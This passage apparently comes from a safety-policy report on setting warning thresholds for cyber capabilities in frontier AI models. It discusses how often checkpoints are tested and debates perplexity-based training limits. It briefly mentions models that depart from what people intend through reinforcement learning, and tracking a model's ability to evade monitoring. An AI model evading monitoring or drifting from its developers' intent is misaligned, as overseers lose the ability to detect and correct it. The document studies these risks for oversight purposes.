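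Many current models may already exceed such a warning level. In the calibration example, which had ten models at each of the abilities −1, 0 and 1, 20 of the 30 models would be at or above it. The level would still exempt a developer's small models from extra testing, but every leading model would trigger it, so it would no longer give warning.

More frequent and more precise tests can restore some of its value:

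| Largest jump between tests | Error margin | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Testing checkpoints helps much more than improving precision, because it reduces the jump between one test and the next. This works only if ability rises fairly evenly during training.

Planning for the largest past jump is also optimistic, because a future jump could exceed it. If jumps came from an unchanging process, the chance that the next would exceed all of the previous five would be one in six. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 past jumps, and no developer has that many comparable generations. UK AISI's shortening doubling times suggest that the process is also changing, which makes a record jump more likely. Allowing for the 1.36-logit gain already seen on Irregular's long scenarios would lower the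 warning level from 0.0 to about −0.4.

Developers need enough time between the warning and the cut score to build safeguards. If scores rise by 0.16 logits a month, they would take about nine months to climb the 1.5 logits from the warning level to the cut score. A model that arrived seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's index, would leave a little over two months. If the safeguards take six months to build, they would not be ready in time, even though the warning had worked as designed.

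Once every new leading model exceeds the warning level, the developer should drop that level and treat each new model as above the cut score from the start of training, with the matching safeguards, until tests show otherwise. This costs more, and it may sometimes be impossible to show that a safe model is safe, but the developer no longer has to predict the size of the next jump in scores.

### Limits based on perplexity

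One proposal from late 2026 avoids the ceiling by not using tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Text is never completely predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but a model can't exhaust the measure the way it can exhaust a test by solving every task.

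Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. A cyber threshold has to specify a particular capability, so a perplexity limit could not replace it.

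The rate at which perplexity falls can also change abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use figures OpenAI published for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, models would reach a limit 0.05 below the current level in less than four months, instead of more than two years.

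Anthropic's response came on 4 December from its chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares the company's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards:

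| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The Lyptus study found that cyber time horizons doubled every few months during much of that period, so a loss limit could have missed most of the growth in hacking ability.

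Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its ability stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

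Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Capping perplexity might therefore cut the rate of progress by half at most. It is unclear whether this applies to closed models or to cyber ability specifically. Companies under a cap would also have a strong reason to put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict.

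Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models both have a loss of 1.0 per word, one that uses 1.25 tokens per word has a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that uses 1.6 has a loss of about 0.63. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference. Ivanov did something similar for the open-weight models.

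Kaplan suggests tracking loss together with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. For cyber, loss would be most useful as a trigger for testing. A developer can measure it during pretraining, before the model can attempt a cyber task, and Kaplan notes that it helps forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. An unusually large fall in loss since the last full cyber evaluation would be a good reason to schedule the next one early, but a small fall would not justify delaying it, because reinforcement learning could still produce a jump in capability.
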